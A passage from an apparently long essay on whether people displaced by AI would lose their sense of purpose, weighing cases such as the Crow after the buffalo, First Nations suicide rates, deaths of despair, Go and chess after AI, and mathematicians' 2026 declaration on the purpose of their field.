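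Lear compares this with a visit to a restaurant. A customer who orders a buffalo burger after the last buffalo has died can't have one, but has still placed an order. If restaurants had disappeared, nobody could even try to order. The Crow warrior was in this second position, unable even to fail at counting a coup, because nothing he did would have been an attempt. Pretty Shield, a Crow woman, said of the same years, "I am trying to live a life I do not understand."

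Few people in a modern society depend on one practice as heavily as the Crow depended on war. Taylor imagines a violinist in a world that has stopped putting on concerts. The violinist loses what matters most, but can still be a husband, a churchgoer or a campaigner. Crow children took their names from famous exploits in war, women gained honour from their husbands' deeds, and people prayed mainly for success in battle. Even fatherhood became hard to understand once a man had no warrior's skills to pass on.

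Lear also asks how anyone could carry on after such a loss. In a dream, Plenty Coups learned that the old life would end and that the Crow should learn from others, as the chickadee does by listening. Lear calls his response radical hope, which is hope for a good future that a person can't describe because the ideas needed to do so don't exist yet. As The University of Chicago Magazine explains, radical hope involves accepting that some things will never come back while staying open to ways of living well that nobody can foresee.

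Plenty Coups acted on this hope. He led the Crow into farming and urged young people to go to university, so that white Americans could not use what they knew to oppress the Crow. He also took delegations to Washington, which helped the Crow keep large areas of land. The Sioux leader Sitting Bull thought it dishonourable to cooperate with the government. Lear declines to say who was right, but Taylor thinks Plenty Coups saw the situation more clearly. Taylor is less sure that people can sustain such a vague hope without faith in something, such as God or human resilience.

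Plenty Coups's story does not fit the redundancy scenario well. He said that nothing happened after the buffalo were gone, yet he spent those years planning for the next generation, which suggests that a person can lose the role that gave life its meaning and still build a future. But he was a chief, with a part to play that most of the Crow did not have, and Lear relies heavily on one remark that an outsider heard through an interpreter. Lear uses the remark to describe a possibility that human beings face, and does not claim that most of the Crow felt this way.

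The Crow had lost much more than a role. Their main source of food was gone, and epidemics had killed many of them. The United States had cut their recognised territory from about 38 million acres in 1851 to about 8 million in 1868, and later took more. Officials decided where they could travel and how their children went to school. These losses could explain fallen hearts even if Lear is wrong about counting coups.

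### Youth suicide in British Columbia

Lear studied one people, but Chandler and Lalonde compared nearly 200 First Nations communities in *Cultural Continuity as a Moderator of Suicide Risk among Canada's First Nations*. First Nations are the indigenous peoples of Canada other than the Inuit and the Métis, and a "band" is one of their officially recognised communities. In British Columbia, the suicide rate among First Nations people aged 15 to 24 was 108 per 100,000 a year between 1987 and 1992, compared with 24 for all young people in the province. But the rate varied enormously between bands.

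The two psychologists argue that people look after themselves partly because they regard the person they will become as themselves, so someone who loses this connection has less of a stake in the future. In an early study, Chandler and a colleague asked adolescents in a psychiatric hospital to explain how they were still the same person despite how much they had changed. About 85% of those at active risk of suicide couldn't give a workable answer, while the other patients could. Severe distress might make the question harder to answer, so the study doesn't show whether the loss of connection came before the suicide risk.

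Chandler and Lalonde then asked whether a whole community could lose its connection with its past and future in the same way. They chose six signs that a band was preserving its culture or regaining control of its affairs, and compared youth suicide rates in bands with and without each one. These are the yearly rates per 100,000 for 1987–1992:

| Marker | Bands with it | Bands without it |
|---|---|---|
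| Self-government | 18 | 121 |
| Early claims to traditional land | 87 | 147 |
| Most children in band-run schools | 71 | 116 |
| Some control of health services | 89 | 125 |
| Buildings for cultural use | 99 | 129 |
| Control of police and fire services | 99 | 124 |

The suicide rate was 138 in bands with none of the markers and zero in bands with all six. Chandler and Lalonde repeated the study for 1993–2000 and added two markers: a majority of women on the band council, and local control of child and family services. Each marker was again associated with a lower suicide rate, and the rate was zero in bands with all eight.

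The number of bands without youth suicides is weak evidence that most communities had found some form of protection, because a small band can easily have none by chance. In the first period, 57% of bands had no youth suicides, but the average band had only about 90 people aged 15 to 24. If every band had been that size and had faced the same risk, about 61% would have had none by chance alone. Chandler and Lalonde accept that some bands may just have been lucky so far. They also point out that the same bands generally had no youth suicides in the second period, but very small bands would often repeat their record by chance as well.

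The gap between bands with and without self-government is harder to attribute to chance, since one rate is more than six times the other. But only 12% of the young people lived in self-governing bands. A band needed self-government to have all six markers, so the perfect record comes from a small part of the population. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because a community in crisis may not have the energy for years of negotiation with the government.

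Poverty explained little of the difference between bands. Chandler and Lalonde ranked them on six measures, including unemployment, crowding and education, and found a correlation with suicide of only 0.11, which could be due to chance. Statistics Canada's *Suicide among First Nations people, Métis and Inuit (2011-2016)* (2019) attributes 78% of the extra risk among First Nations adults aged 25 and over to income, employment, education, marital status and whether they lived on a reserve. These findings can both be true because nearly all the bands were poor, so poverty could raise the risk in all of them without explaining why one had a higher suicide rate than another.

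It is also unclear what the markers measure. A band that runs its own fire service has gained control over that service, but has not necessarily preserved its culture. Oster, Grier and colleagues (2014) make a similar point in *Cultural continuity, traditional Indigenous language, and diabetes in Alberta First Nations*, and add that as far as they knew, nobody had repeated the suicide research elsewhere. They used knowledge of the traditional language as a more direct measure of culture. Among 31 First Nations in Alberta, diabetes was less common where more people knew the language, even after adjusting for socioeconomic differences. A review, *Health effects of Indigenous language use and revitalization*, also found that 78.9% of reports on language use and mental health or suicide were positive.

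These communities had lost land, languages and self-rule, and for decades the government had taken children away from their families. Nearly every band had been through this, so comparing them can't show how much harm came from losing a role, but it is better evidence about recovery. If the markers do protect people, even after these losses communities could give their young people a future by regaining control of their own affairs.

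### High suicide rates despite self-rule

The Inuit of northern Canada are the main counterexample to Chandler and Lalonde's findings. Penney, Senécal and colleagues (2008), in *Suicide in Inuit Nunaat*, studied four regions that had all settled their land claims. Most had a good deal of local government, and Inuit languages were still strong. Chandler and Lalonde's findings would predict low suicide rates there, but the four regions' combined rate rose from 60 per 100,000 in 1989–1993 to 112 in 1999–2003.

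Some of this self-government may have come too late to help, since the government of Nunavut, the largest region, took office only in 1999. But Nunavik, in northern Quebec, had had regional government since the 1970s and had the highest rate in 1999–2003, at 160.

Traditional culture was not consistently associated with lower suicide rates either. In communities where most people spoke an Inuit language at home, the rate was 96, compared with 49 elsewhere. The rate was also higher where more households hunted, fished or gathered food, but lower where more people spent at least a month a year on the land. Apart from people's own reports that suicide was a problem, family ties were associated with the largest difference in rates. Communities where the most people had strong ties to relatives living nearby had a rate of 32, compared with 80 in the rest.

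Work and school seemed to matter too. The rate was 52 in the communities with the highest employment and 87 in the others, and the gap was similar for school attendance. This could mean that people do better when they have a role, or just when they have an income. Penney and colleagues warn that many of these factors are related, and that language in particular varies between regions. Communities where people mostly speak an Inuit language may differ from the rest in many other ways.

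More than 80% of the suicides were among men and boys. Some researchers suggest that Inuit men lost more of their role than women did, because women's traditional work carried over into a wage economy more easily than hunting did. That would fit Marienthal, where women were busier than men. But boys in British Columbia as a whole are also about four times as likely as girls to die by suicide, so the male majority among the Inuit is poor evidence that losing a role was the cause.

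### Why Melanesia's population fell

W. H. R. Rivers, a British anthropologist and doctor known for treating shell-shocked officers in the First World War, proposed in *Essays on the Depopulation of Melanesia* (1922) that a people could die out because they had lost interest in life. Populations were shrinking across Melanesia, the islands north and east of Australia. On Eddystone Island (now called Simbo) in the Solomon Islands, Rivers used family trees to estimate that the share of marriages without children had risen from about a fifth to about half over three generations.

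Rivers put part of the blame on the British ban on head-hunting. Islanders had built canoes, raised pigs, held feasts and performed rites in connection with the raids, and much of this lapsed when the raids stopped. He thought that people with little left to live for died more easily of disease and chose to have fewer children. By his account, islanders asked why they should bring children into the world only to work for the white man. He suggested keeping the old ceremonies but using a pig's head instead of a human one, and replacing the raids with canoe races.

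Later researchers found that much of the population decline in the Pacific islands could be explained more simply by diseases that Europeans had brought, to which islanders had little immunity. A measles epidemic in Fiji in 1875 killed at least a fifth of the population within months. An earlier explanation was that islanders had stopped having children after deciding that the future belonged to somebody else, which would make this the closest historical case to the lost-future loop.

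Disease can also explain the childless marriages. Gonorrhoea can leave people infertile without killing them, and they may not know why. Roy Scragg, a doctor who studied the island of New Ireland in the 1950s, linked its low birth rate to gonorrhoea. The geographer Tim Bayliss-Smith later re-examined Rivers's material from Simbo and also pointed to sexually transmitted infections. Rivers had assumed that couples were mostly avoiding children on purpose, but family trees don't show how many children people wanted.

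Melanesian populations later recovered, growing quickly after the Second World War as medical care improved, even though head-hunting did not return. This counts against Rivers's explanation, though not decisively, since churches and new political movements may have given people other things to live for. The islanders had also lost land and self-rule, and many young men were away for years working on plantations, which would have reduced births regardless of what people thought about the future.

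### Deaths of despair in the United States

The economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton use the term "deaths of despair" for deaths from suicide, drug overdose and alcoholic liver disease. These deaths rose sharply among middle-aged white Americans from the late 1990s, mainly those without a four-year college degree. In their book *Deaths of Despair and the Future of Capitalism* (2020), Case and Deaton trace the rise to the long decline of working-class jobs. *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026) quotes a passage in which they write that jobs are the basis of working-class customs and routines. Case and Deaton think people despair mainly because they lose meaning, dignity and self-respect as marriages and communities break down, and less because they lose money.

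There is good evidence that losing factory jobs contributed to fatal overdoses. In *Trade Liberalization and Mortality* (2020), Justin Pierce and Peter Schott studied a change in American trade policy. Until 2000, tariffs on Chinese goods could have jumped in any year that Congress failed to renew the lower rates. When Congress removed this threat, Chinese competition increased most in the industries that had faced the largest potential jump. Counties that depended on those industries lost more manufacturing jobs than others, and fatal overdoses rose more there, particularly among white people of working age.

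Atheendar Venkataramani and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern when car factories closed. Five years after a closure, opioid overdose deaths were about 85% higher than expected from the trend in similar counties where the factories stayed open. Local workers did not choose when a plant closed, so this is better evidence than a simple comparison of rich and poor places.

Researchers disagree about how much of the national rise in drug deaths such losses explain. In *Drivers of the fatal drug epidemic* (2019), Christopher Ruhm estimated that worsening economic conditions accounted for less than a tenth of the rise between 1999 and 2015. He thinks the availability and danger of the drugs mattered much more. Drug deaths rose more in counties in economic decline, but most of the link disappeared when he allowed for other differences between counties.

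Abby Alpert and colleagues tested the role of supply in *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (2022). When the painkiller OxyContin came on the market in 1996, five states required doctors to prescribe such drugs on special triplicate forms. Its maker expected low sales in those states, so it marketed the drug less there. Overdose deaths then grew much more slowly there than in the rest of the country. American overdose deaths fell by about a quarter in 2024, although the lost factory jobs had not come back.

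Drug supply and despair can both matter, because a dangerous drug will probably kill more people in a town where more people want to escape their lives. But if Ruhm is roughly right, there was much less despair than the rise in deaths suggests. Most other rich countries lost factory jobs too, but without a comparable rise in deaths.

American factory workers lost wages along with their role, and often the health insurance that came with the job. Their towns lost tax revenue, and many of the workers divorced or never married. As with the lower birth rates in such places, we can't tell how much of the harm came from feeling unneeded.

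### Calhoun's mouse colony

People discussing a future without work often cite John Calhoun's mouse experiment. In 1968 Calhoun, a researcher at the US National Institute of Mental Health, put four pairs of mice in an enclosure with ample food, water and nesting material, and no predators. The colony grew to about 2,200 mice in a year and a half. Soon afterwards the mice stopped raising young successfully, and the colony eventually died out. Some males, which Calhoun called "the beautiful ones", neither fought nor mated, and spent their time eating, sleeping and grooming themselves.

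Calhoun thought the colony had produced more young mice than there were social roles for them to fill, and he drew a direct comparison with people. But the experiment was not a clean test of redundancy, because it did not separate a shortage of roles from a shortage of space. Young mice normally leave to find their own territory, and these could not. They were also all descended from eight animals, so inbreeding is another possible cause. Calhoun had no second colony with the same crowding but more roles, so we can't know which of these problems mattered most.

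Crowding does not have such dramatic effects on people. In the 1970s, the psychologist Jonathan Freedman put volunteers in crowded rooms and found no general harm to their behaviour or performance. More importantly, the redundancy scenario depends on people hearing a forecast, drawing a conclusion about their own worth and deciding not to prepare for the future, none of which mice can do. Mice also can't invent new roles when roles are scarce, as Plenty Coups did.

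### If people lose only their role

A rich society made redundant by machines might keep its land, its hospitals and its elections. The human communities above all lost other things along with their role, so they can't show what would happen to such a society. But they give some idea of which other losses would make redundancy more dangerous.

The philosopher Santiago Mejia thinks Lear's argument applies to rich societies too. According to Scripter, Mejia argues that people there organise their lives around paid work. If it disappeared, they might no longer understand what a good life was, much as the Crow no longer understood courage. Scripter agrees that losing work would do serious harm, but thinks Mejia hasn't explained how a culture's confusion makes an individual's life less meaningful. An economist who lost a job to AI might understand exactly what had happened and feel the loss just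 as badly as someone who didn't.

An essay in The Point suggests merit as a modern equivalent of counting coups. People praise a student for a good essay because they think the student wrote it. If machines help with everything and nobody cares who did the work, such praise may stop making sense, and someone who insists on writing unaided may seem like a hobbyist with a typewriter. Some young mathematicians surveyed in 2026 had a similar worry about proofs.

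Even so, most people today are more like Taylor's violinist than a Crow warrior. They have families, friends, faiths and causes that do not depend on their job. Taylor adds that modern societies teach people to reinvent themselves when their trade disappears, which should help as long as there are other roles to take up. Losing paid work would probably hurt many people badly without leaving them unable to make sense of the rest of their lives.

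The loss of self-rule may be a greater danger. In British Columbia, self-government had the strongest link with low suicide rates, although the Inuit regions show that it does not guarantee them. If a government no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes, citizens could keep a good income and still lose control of their schools, land and laws. That loss would make them more like the dispossessed communities, despite their wealth.

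Age may also matter. Penney and colleagues describe a theory that young Inuit men were most at risk when they were caught between two "life scripts", a traditional one that no longer worked and a modern one they could not yet follow. Poverty and unemployment made this worse, so the same might not happen in a rich society. But if it did, a child born after most jobs had gone might be safer than a twenty-year-old who had trained for a career, lost any chance of having one, and knew nobody who had grown old without one.

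## Whether a purpose requires being needed

The scenario assumes that people whom the economy doesn't need will find nothing worth aiming at. But many people, including dukes and chess players, have lived without being economically needed and still made plans that would outlast them. If they can do it, believing that nobody will pay for one's work might be unpleasant but not dangerous, and the lost-future loop might never start.

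Arguments about a world without work often slide between three different things:

- Being needed by the economy: someone will pay enough for a person's work to cover that person's upkeep.
- Being needed by someone: a particular person would be worse off without them.
- Having something worth doing: an activity is reason enough to do it, even if somebody else could do it better.

A man who looks after his disabled brother is needed by his brother but not by the economy. A retired woman practising the cello may have a purpose even though nobody needs her to play. A salesman who despises what he sells is needed by the economy but, at least at work, has no sense of purpose and nobody who needs him personally. Someone who hears a forecast about AI and decides that nothing is worth the effort has lost at most the economy's need for them, but assumes they have lost their purpose too.

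### Courtiers, committee women and the West End

In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, Collier looks at groups whose lives did not revolve around jobs, to guess how people might live once machines do the work. One group is the aristocrats of the French and Russian courts, who lived off their land and connections. The duc de Saint-Simon, a courtier of Louis XIV, spent much of his life disputing who could use a certain heraldic emblem and whether magistrates could wear ceremonial hats in front of dukes.

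Fights over precedence were silly, but a duke who took part in them was also fighting for his heirs, and landed families in much of Europe used legal settlements to stop any one heir from selling the estate. These aristocrats planned further ahead than most people with jobs do. But their families needed them to carry on the line, and some of them governed provinces or led armies. They are therefore evidence that people can have a purpose without a wage, but much weaker evidence that people can have one when nobody depends on them.

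Collier's second, more modern group comes from a 1984 study by the sociologist Susan Ostrander of upper-class women in a Midwestern American city, only one of whom had a job. They spent most of their time volunteering, which meant sitting on the boards of hospitals, charities and the opera and asking other rich people for money. About a third disliked volunteering but did it anyway. One admitted that she got her satisfaction from the "illusion of being useful". This counts against the optimistic case, because these women were comfortable and still felt they had to look useful. However, they lived among people who admired work, and Saint-Simon, who did not, seems never to have worried about being useful.

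The third group, working-class Italian Americans in Boston's West End, had neither money nor titles. The sociologist Herbert Gans lived among them in 1957 and 1958. The men had insecure, dead-end jobs and thought little about them. They spent their evenings with siblings, cousins and old friends, and they respected a good talker more than a man with a good job.

This is the most encouraging of the three cases, because the way of life did not depend on servants. But West Enders bullied boys who did too well at school, distrusted anyone who tried to lead, and repeatedly failed to organise when the city decided to demolish their homes. Judged by their study and public life, they would seem to have stopped building a future, although they were plainly not in despair. The more ambitious had already moved out, and Gans thought the rest had good reason to distrust institutions that had never done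 much for them.

Collier concludes that people can do without work but not without the respect of their peers, and that a job lets them earn that respect by what they do instead of whom they know. Inherited rank could not give everyone this respect, because it requires some people to rank below others. Belonging to a close-knit group could, but she expects such groups to be conformist and hard on outsiders.

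### Chess and Go after the machines won

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Twenty-five years later the website Chess.com passed 100 million registered members. Many of those accounts are idle, and a pandemic and a hit television series had just brought in new players, but the machines' superiority evidently did not put people off chess.

The evidence from Go is less clear. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. *8 years later* (Lee, 2024), an article on Google's own blog, says the game then became even more popular in Korea. In Japan, leisure surveys show the number of players falling, but it had been falling for decades before AlphaGo.

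Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman Go program to rate 5.8 million moves that professionals had made since 1950. The quality of the players' decisions had hardly changed for decades, then rose soon after AlphaGo's victory. Players also tried more moves that nobody had made before, and these tended to be good. Some of the improvement may come from memorising what the programs play. Even so, the players got better at Go just after learning that they would never be the best at it, which is the opposite of what the redundancy loop predicts.

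But the professionals had not become economically redundant. Sponsors and fans pay to watch people play each other, so a stronger machine did not compete for the same prize money. Amateurs are a better test, because nobody ever needed their games. The chess rating system helps to explain why so many of them keep playing. A player's expected score against an opponent rated d points higher is 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)), where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A club player rated 1,200 expects to score half the points against someone with the same rating, but only about one point in a million games against a program rated 3,600. The program's strength does not change the player's chances against an equal, and those chances make an evening at the club worth attending.

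### Why Lee Sedol retired

Lee retired in 2019, aged 36. He told the Yonhap news agency that becoming number one no longer put him at the top because "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (quoted in ITPro's *Go champion quits because of "unbeatable" AI*). Five years later he said that losing had in a sense meant that "my entire world was collapsing" (reprinted in The Star's *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns*, 2024). He had thought of Go as an art and an expression of his character (The Decoder's *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling with AI*). AlphaGo may not have been his only reason for retiring, since he had also fallen out with the Korean players' association over money.

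Lee's case is almost the reverse of the redundancy scenario. He could still have earned a good living from Go, but he no longer thought the work worth doing. He had valued being the best player, and a machine can take that away without reducing a person's income. Most professionals kept playing, perhaps because most had never been the best and so had not lost what he lost.

Lee did not give up on the future either. By July 2026 he was a special professor at a South Korean university (Jo, 2026, *Lee Sedol Says AI Will Widen Social Gaps*). That March he had demonstrated a new Go program in Seoul, where AlphaGo had beaten him, and suggested that AI could make the game easier to take up (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Can't stop AI in Go*). He still has reservations about AI as a teacher, and compares learning Go from it to looking at the answer sheet (The Asia Business Daily, *It Felt Like Playing Tennis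 Against a Wall*).

### Why most work is unlike chess

Chess players lose nothing by banning computers from their games, because a chess game has no product apart from the game itself. But most work makes something that somebody wants, and Restrepo's example of sick children suggests that few people would accept a worse product so that a person could have the satisfaction of making it.

Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, notes in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* that he knows of nobody who gave up the high jump when aeroplanes arrived. A reader, Jason Polak, objected in the comments that spectators at a high jump want to see a person jump, whereas with art and ideas people want the finished thing. The computer-game experiment described earlier supports Polak, since buyers paid no more for a game when they knew a person had designed it. Lederman replied that people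 might learn to value art and ideas differently, which is possible but hard to count on.

Human mathematics may not keep its appeal the way human chess has. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *Audience at a Magic Show*, a blogger and self-described lifelong onlooker argues that people will keep watching the chess champion Magnus Carlsen because it is fun to see a human play, but will want only the results from mathematics. Peter Woit of Columbia University argues in *Requiem for a Field?* (2026) that a chess tournament can keep computers out, whereas research may come to resemble a tournament in which everyone uses a chess program and not everyone admits it, which would make winning mean something quite different.

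Contests could still give many people something to do, provided those people don't have to earn a living from them. An audience of millions can support a few thousand players, but eight billion people couldn't all make a living by competing, and they wouldn't need to in a society rich enough to support everyone.

### When effort becomes optional

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would be left to do if technology had solved nearly every practical problem. He distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the jobs, but people still have reason to exercise for their health, study to learn things and bring up their children. In deep redundancy, those reasons weaken too, because technology can produce the same results without the effort. For example, if a pill kept people as fit as running does, only those who like running would still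 run.

Bostrom extends this to parents. He suggests that if a robot never lost its temper and taught a child better than the parents could, parents who insisted on raising the child themselves might be putting their own wishes before the child's. Deep redundancy, unlike economic redundancy, would therefore threaten the second item on the list above, being needed by someone. Lederman is not convinced, because so little depends on changing a nappy perfectly, compared with curing a disease, and the value of looking after one another may outweigh doing it a bit worse than a machine would.

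Bostrom thinks people who aren't needed could still have very good lives. They could feel enormous pleasure and pay attention to beautiful or important things. They could do things for their own sake, or set themselves goals and rule out shortcuts. His last defence comes closest to restoring a need for people. Some purposes depend on other people's wishes or on a tradition, and only a particular person can fulfil them. For example, if a dying woman wants her son to speak at her funeral, a machine can't fulfil her wish by giving a better speech.

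John Danaher, an Irish legal philosopher, is more eager than Bostrom for work to end. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019) he argues that most jobs are bad for most people and that we should hasten their end. But he concedes that automation could cut the link between what people do and good outcomes in the world. If machines cure diseases and find theorems, people enjoy the results without having achieved them. His solution is games in a wide sense, including crafts and invented worlds. On one influential account, an achievement is something difficult that a person brings about through their own competence. A hard climb is therefore an achievement even if a helicopter could have landed on the summit. But some achievements also do good for other people, and games can't supply that.

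Danaher draws on Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Suits argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that people in a utopia would have nothing to do except play, but he was not sure they could bear it. Near the end of the book, he imagines utopians who have plenty of worthwhile games but cannot stand knowing that these are games. They persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than houses built by computers, and that solved scientific problems need solving again. Eventually they ban the computers.

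Lederman reaches a more hopeful conclusion, though he still has fits of dread about once a week. He considers two things that machines might take away:

- Discovery: he decides that being first doesn't matter in itself. If we learned that aliens had found penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we would not think Fleming's life any worse, because he still saved all those people.
- Service: work that meets other people's needs is good in itself, so its end would be a real loss. But he thinks love, art and freely chosen projects could more than make up for it, and that it would be narcissistic to regret the end of disease because it leaves nobody to rescue.

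Lederman compares the loss of work to the loss of dialects in the Italian valley where his wife's family lives, which have separate words for boiled and dried chestnuts. Young people no longer speak them, and old people mourn this without wanting to return to a time when they could not count on a meal. Lederman thinks people like him could similarly grieve for work in a world that was better without it. He was brought up to admire discoverers and doubts he could ever feel proud of a life spent on games, though his grandchildren might.

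If Lederman is right, the danger is greatest for people who are already adults when the change comes, and those same people will decide whether to have children.

### What depends on other people carrying on

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler offers a reason to think that purpose doesn't require being needed, and also a reason to worry. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal life, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. In another version, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone has become infertile, but nobody dies early. Scheffler thinks most of us would lose heart in either case, and that much of what we do would seem pointless. Someone looking for a cure for cancer that is decades away would have an obvious reason to stop. He suspects that people would also care less about writing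 books, improving institutions and perhaps even many ordinary pleasures.

Scheffler uses "afterlife" to mean the survival of other people after one's own death. He concludes that, in some ways, it matters more to us that strangers will be alive in a hundred years than that we will be. This is a conjecture about how people would react, and the philosophers who reply to him in the book question how far it holds. Harry Frankfurt thinks that music and friendship would keep their value. Susan Wolf thinks that people might recover from the first shock and find good reason to look after one another. Scheffler also discusses the boy in the film *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe will one day break apart. We laugh at the boy even though humanity will surely end at some point, so we seem to depend on believing that it won't end soon.

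The argument does not require anyone to be needed. If machines had made people's work worthless in a society full of children, that society would still easily pass Scheffler's test. A choirmaster there could train singers for a concert ten years away and expect an audience.

Withdrawal can spread because each person's reasons for taking part depend partly on whether others carry on. Suppose 100 people keep up a town's school, clubs and festivals, and ten drop out because they think people like themselves have no future. Twenty others were willing to continue only if at least 95 people did, so they stop too, leaving 70. Another thirty needed at least 80, so they also stop. The last forty carry on regardless of how many others do. Sixty people have now given up, and fifty of them never doubted their own worth. They stopped because they reasonably concluded that there would soon be nothing to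 belong to. If only four people had dropped out at the start, 96 would have remained and nobody would have followed them.

One person's discouragement could spread to others, and parenthood may be where this matters most. A teacher, a composer and a couple restoring an old house all count on other people's children, so they have a little less reason to continue their work when fewer children are born. But the effect has limits. When a town is short of volunteers, each remaining one matters more, and some people keep singing in a choir because they know it would collapse without them.

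Scheffler's argument also helps to distinguish two kinds of despair about AI. The cancer researcher in his story despairs because there will be no patients. A cancer researcher today may despair because a machine will cure the patients instead. Today's researcher has lost a role, but what they were working for will still happen, and sooner. A choirmaster can't take the same comfort from a machine that sings beautifully with no one there to hear it.

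### Too much meaning or too little

In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind in July, Tyler Cowen (2026) predicted that people will be "drenched in meaning", to the point of exhaustion, because AI will force them to rebuild every human institution. He had seen one research organisation advertise for a single person to do the work of a whole think tank with AI agents, and he expects something similar in governments, charities and Hollywood. Americans took about forty years to distribute electricity well, and Cowen thinks AI will take less time, but far more than a year or two.

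He also expects people to work harder for now, because an hour spent learning to use AI benefits them for years. He expects leisure to come later and all at once, much like retirement. Until then, he says, an 18-year-old has to work hard to avoid falling behind.

Cowen's talk is a weaker objection to the scenario than it first appears, because he rejects its starting point of mass unemployment. He thinks huge numbers of people will gather data for AI or serve as experimental subjects, and that foreign governments will want human advisers to help them adopt AI. The economy would need people who have to rebuild every institution, so his argument can't show whether they would manage if they weren't needed. The 18-year-old who works hard for fear of falling behind is busy, but does not obviously have too much meaning.

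He says two-thirds of successful London professionals who went to the right schools and followed the rules may be "toast" within 20 to 25 years. He also expects it to become harder for a young person to make a name as an intellectual, as he did.

L. M. Sacasas, who writes *The Convivial Society*, a newsletter on technology and moral life, comes closer to the opposite view. In *Do Not Resign From Life* (June 2026), he proposes that the arc of AI, as companies now deploy it, "bends toward demoralization". He attributes this partly to software that keeps offering to take over activities that give people satisfaction, such as a school laptop that shows the prompt "Help me write" to a sixth-grader working on an essay. He thinks AI also demoralizes people who never accept the offer, and quotes Marc Watkins, a university teacher, who thinks students can come to doubt that their skills matter just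 by watching classmates use AI and hearing professors talk about it.

Sacasas calls his evidence anecdotal, and much of it comes from universities, where people have more reason than most to care about writing. In an earlier post, The Convivial Society's *Out of the Wilderness*, he suggested that a burned-out society had become demoralised. Cowen's overworked 18-year-old sounds burned out rather than demoralised. Both sorts of student surely exist. Cowen also describes a 15-year-old with terrible grades who is entirely absorbed in his AI company. But Gallup found that few young Americans were excited by AI, which suggests that students like him are less common than students like Watkins's.

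Sacasas argues that people were wrong to base their dignity on being able to do what nothing else can. Aircraft fly faster and further than a swallow-tailed kite, but that doesn't mean the bird should stay on the ground. In Sacasas's view, people should think, write and argue because it makes them happy.

This works well for playing the cello or spending an evening in conversation, but it is less help to someone who became a doctor so that fewer people would die. The kite also flies partly to catch food, and the example doesn't show whether it would fly as much if food were brought to its nest, which is roughly the question about people.

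### Mathematicians restate their purpose

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, 25 Fields medallists tried to say what mathematics is for. Their declaration, which Tao posted on his blog (Tao 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*), failed to convince several of the young mathematicians surveyed that autumn. The signatories argue that famous problems have always been landmarks, because whoever solved one had usually found a new idea, which others then discussed and simplified until it was fit for a textbook. They say AI companies treat the solution itself as the goal, and they fear that a mass of true-or-false answers will destroy the conditions in which ideas develop. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the 25, compares the companies' approach to being airdropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it (Hindustan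 Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*).

The idea that solving problems was never the point of mathematics is older than mathematicians' recent defeat at it, so they did not invent it to explain away the loss. In June the Fields medallist Peter Scholze was already saying that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding (Universiteit Leiden, 2026), and William Thurston had argued much the same in a well-known 1994 essay.

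The declaration gives two different reasons for mathematicians to carry on. The first is that the world still needs them to develop AI's ideas. *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) makes the related argument that people who lack understanding can't work out which questions to ask, so nobody can simply request answers from a machine. Both claims could become false if AI gets better at explaining its ideas and at choosing questions.

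The second reason would hold even then. If the goal is for people to understand mathematics, a machine could teach them superbly, but they would still have to do the learning themselves. This shifts the purpose of mathematics from being needed by the economy to having something worth doing, and it is perhaps the clearest public attempt so far by a threatened profession to make that shift.

The new statement of purpose doesn't suit everyone. Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but refused to sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he explains that some mathematicians solve problems mainly in order to understand, while others value understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems. He puts himself nearer the second group and did not want to tell such people that their temperament was wrong. Someone who loved solving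 problems can't start loving understanding more just because a declaration says it was the purpose all along. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, raises a different objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He argues that what counts as understanding has changed before, and that it may now take a whole community of mathematicians to interpret what an AI produces.

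Gowers himself is carrying on after the need for his work has gone. His group at Cambridge had been trying to get computers to prove theorems by studying how people do it. Language models now prove theorems without that understanding, so one of the main motivations for the work has disappeared. He still thinks the question of how people prove theorems is very interesting and worth pursuing. But he is eminent and has a secure position, and the same loss might lead a student choosing a career to pick a different field.

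More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within about a week, which shows that many like its account of what mathematics is for. The signatories describe a "human transmission chain", in which each generation teaches the next. This requires successors who want to learn, and the signatories can't supply them. Brandenberger and colleagues opened their survey of young mathematicians six days after the declaration appeared, and most of those who answered had become less likely to stay.

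## What could interrupt the loop

The Fields medallists' declaration offered young mathematicians a purpose, but no income or jobs. Someone who has lost their work to a machine may need all three, as well as time to adjust and a way to defend what they have. Some remedies would still help if machines could do every job for less money than people, while others help only as long as somebody will pay for human work.

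### Money without work

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial in Texas and Illinois that gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. Another 2,000 people received $50 a month for comparison. All were aged 21 to 40 and had low incomes, so the larger payment raised the average household's income by about 40%.

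Those who got $1,000 worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group and mostly had more leisure. Their wellbeing improved in the first year, then fell back to that group's level.

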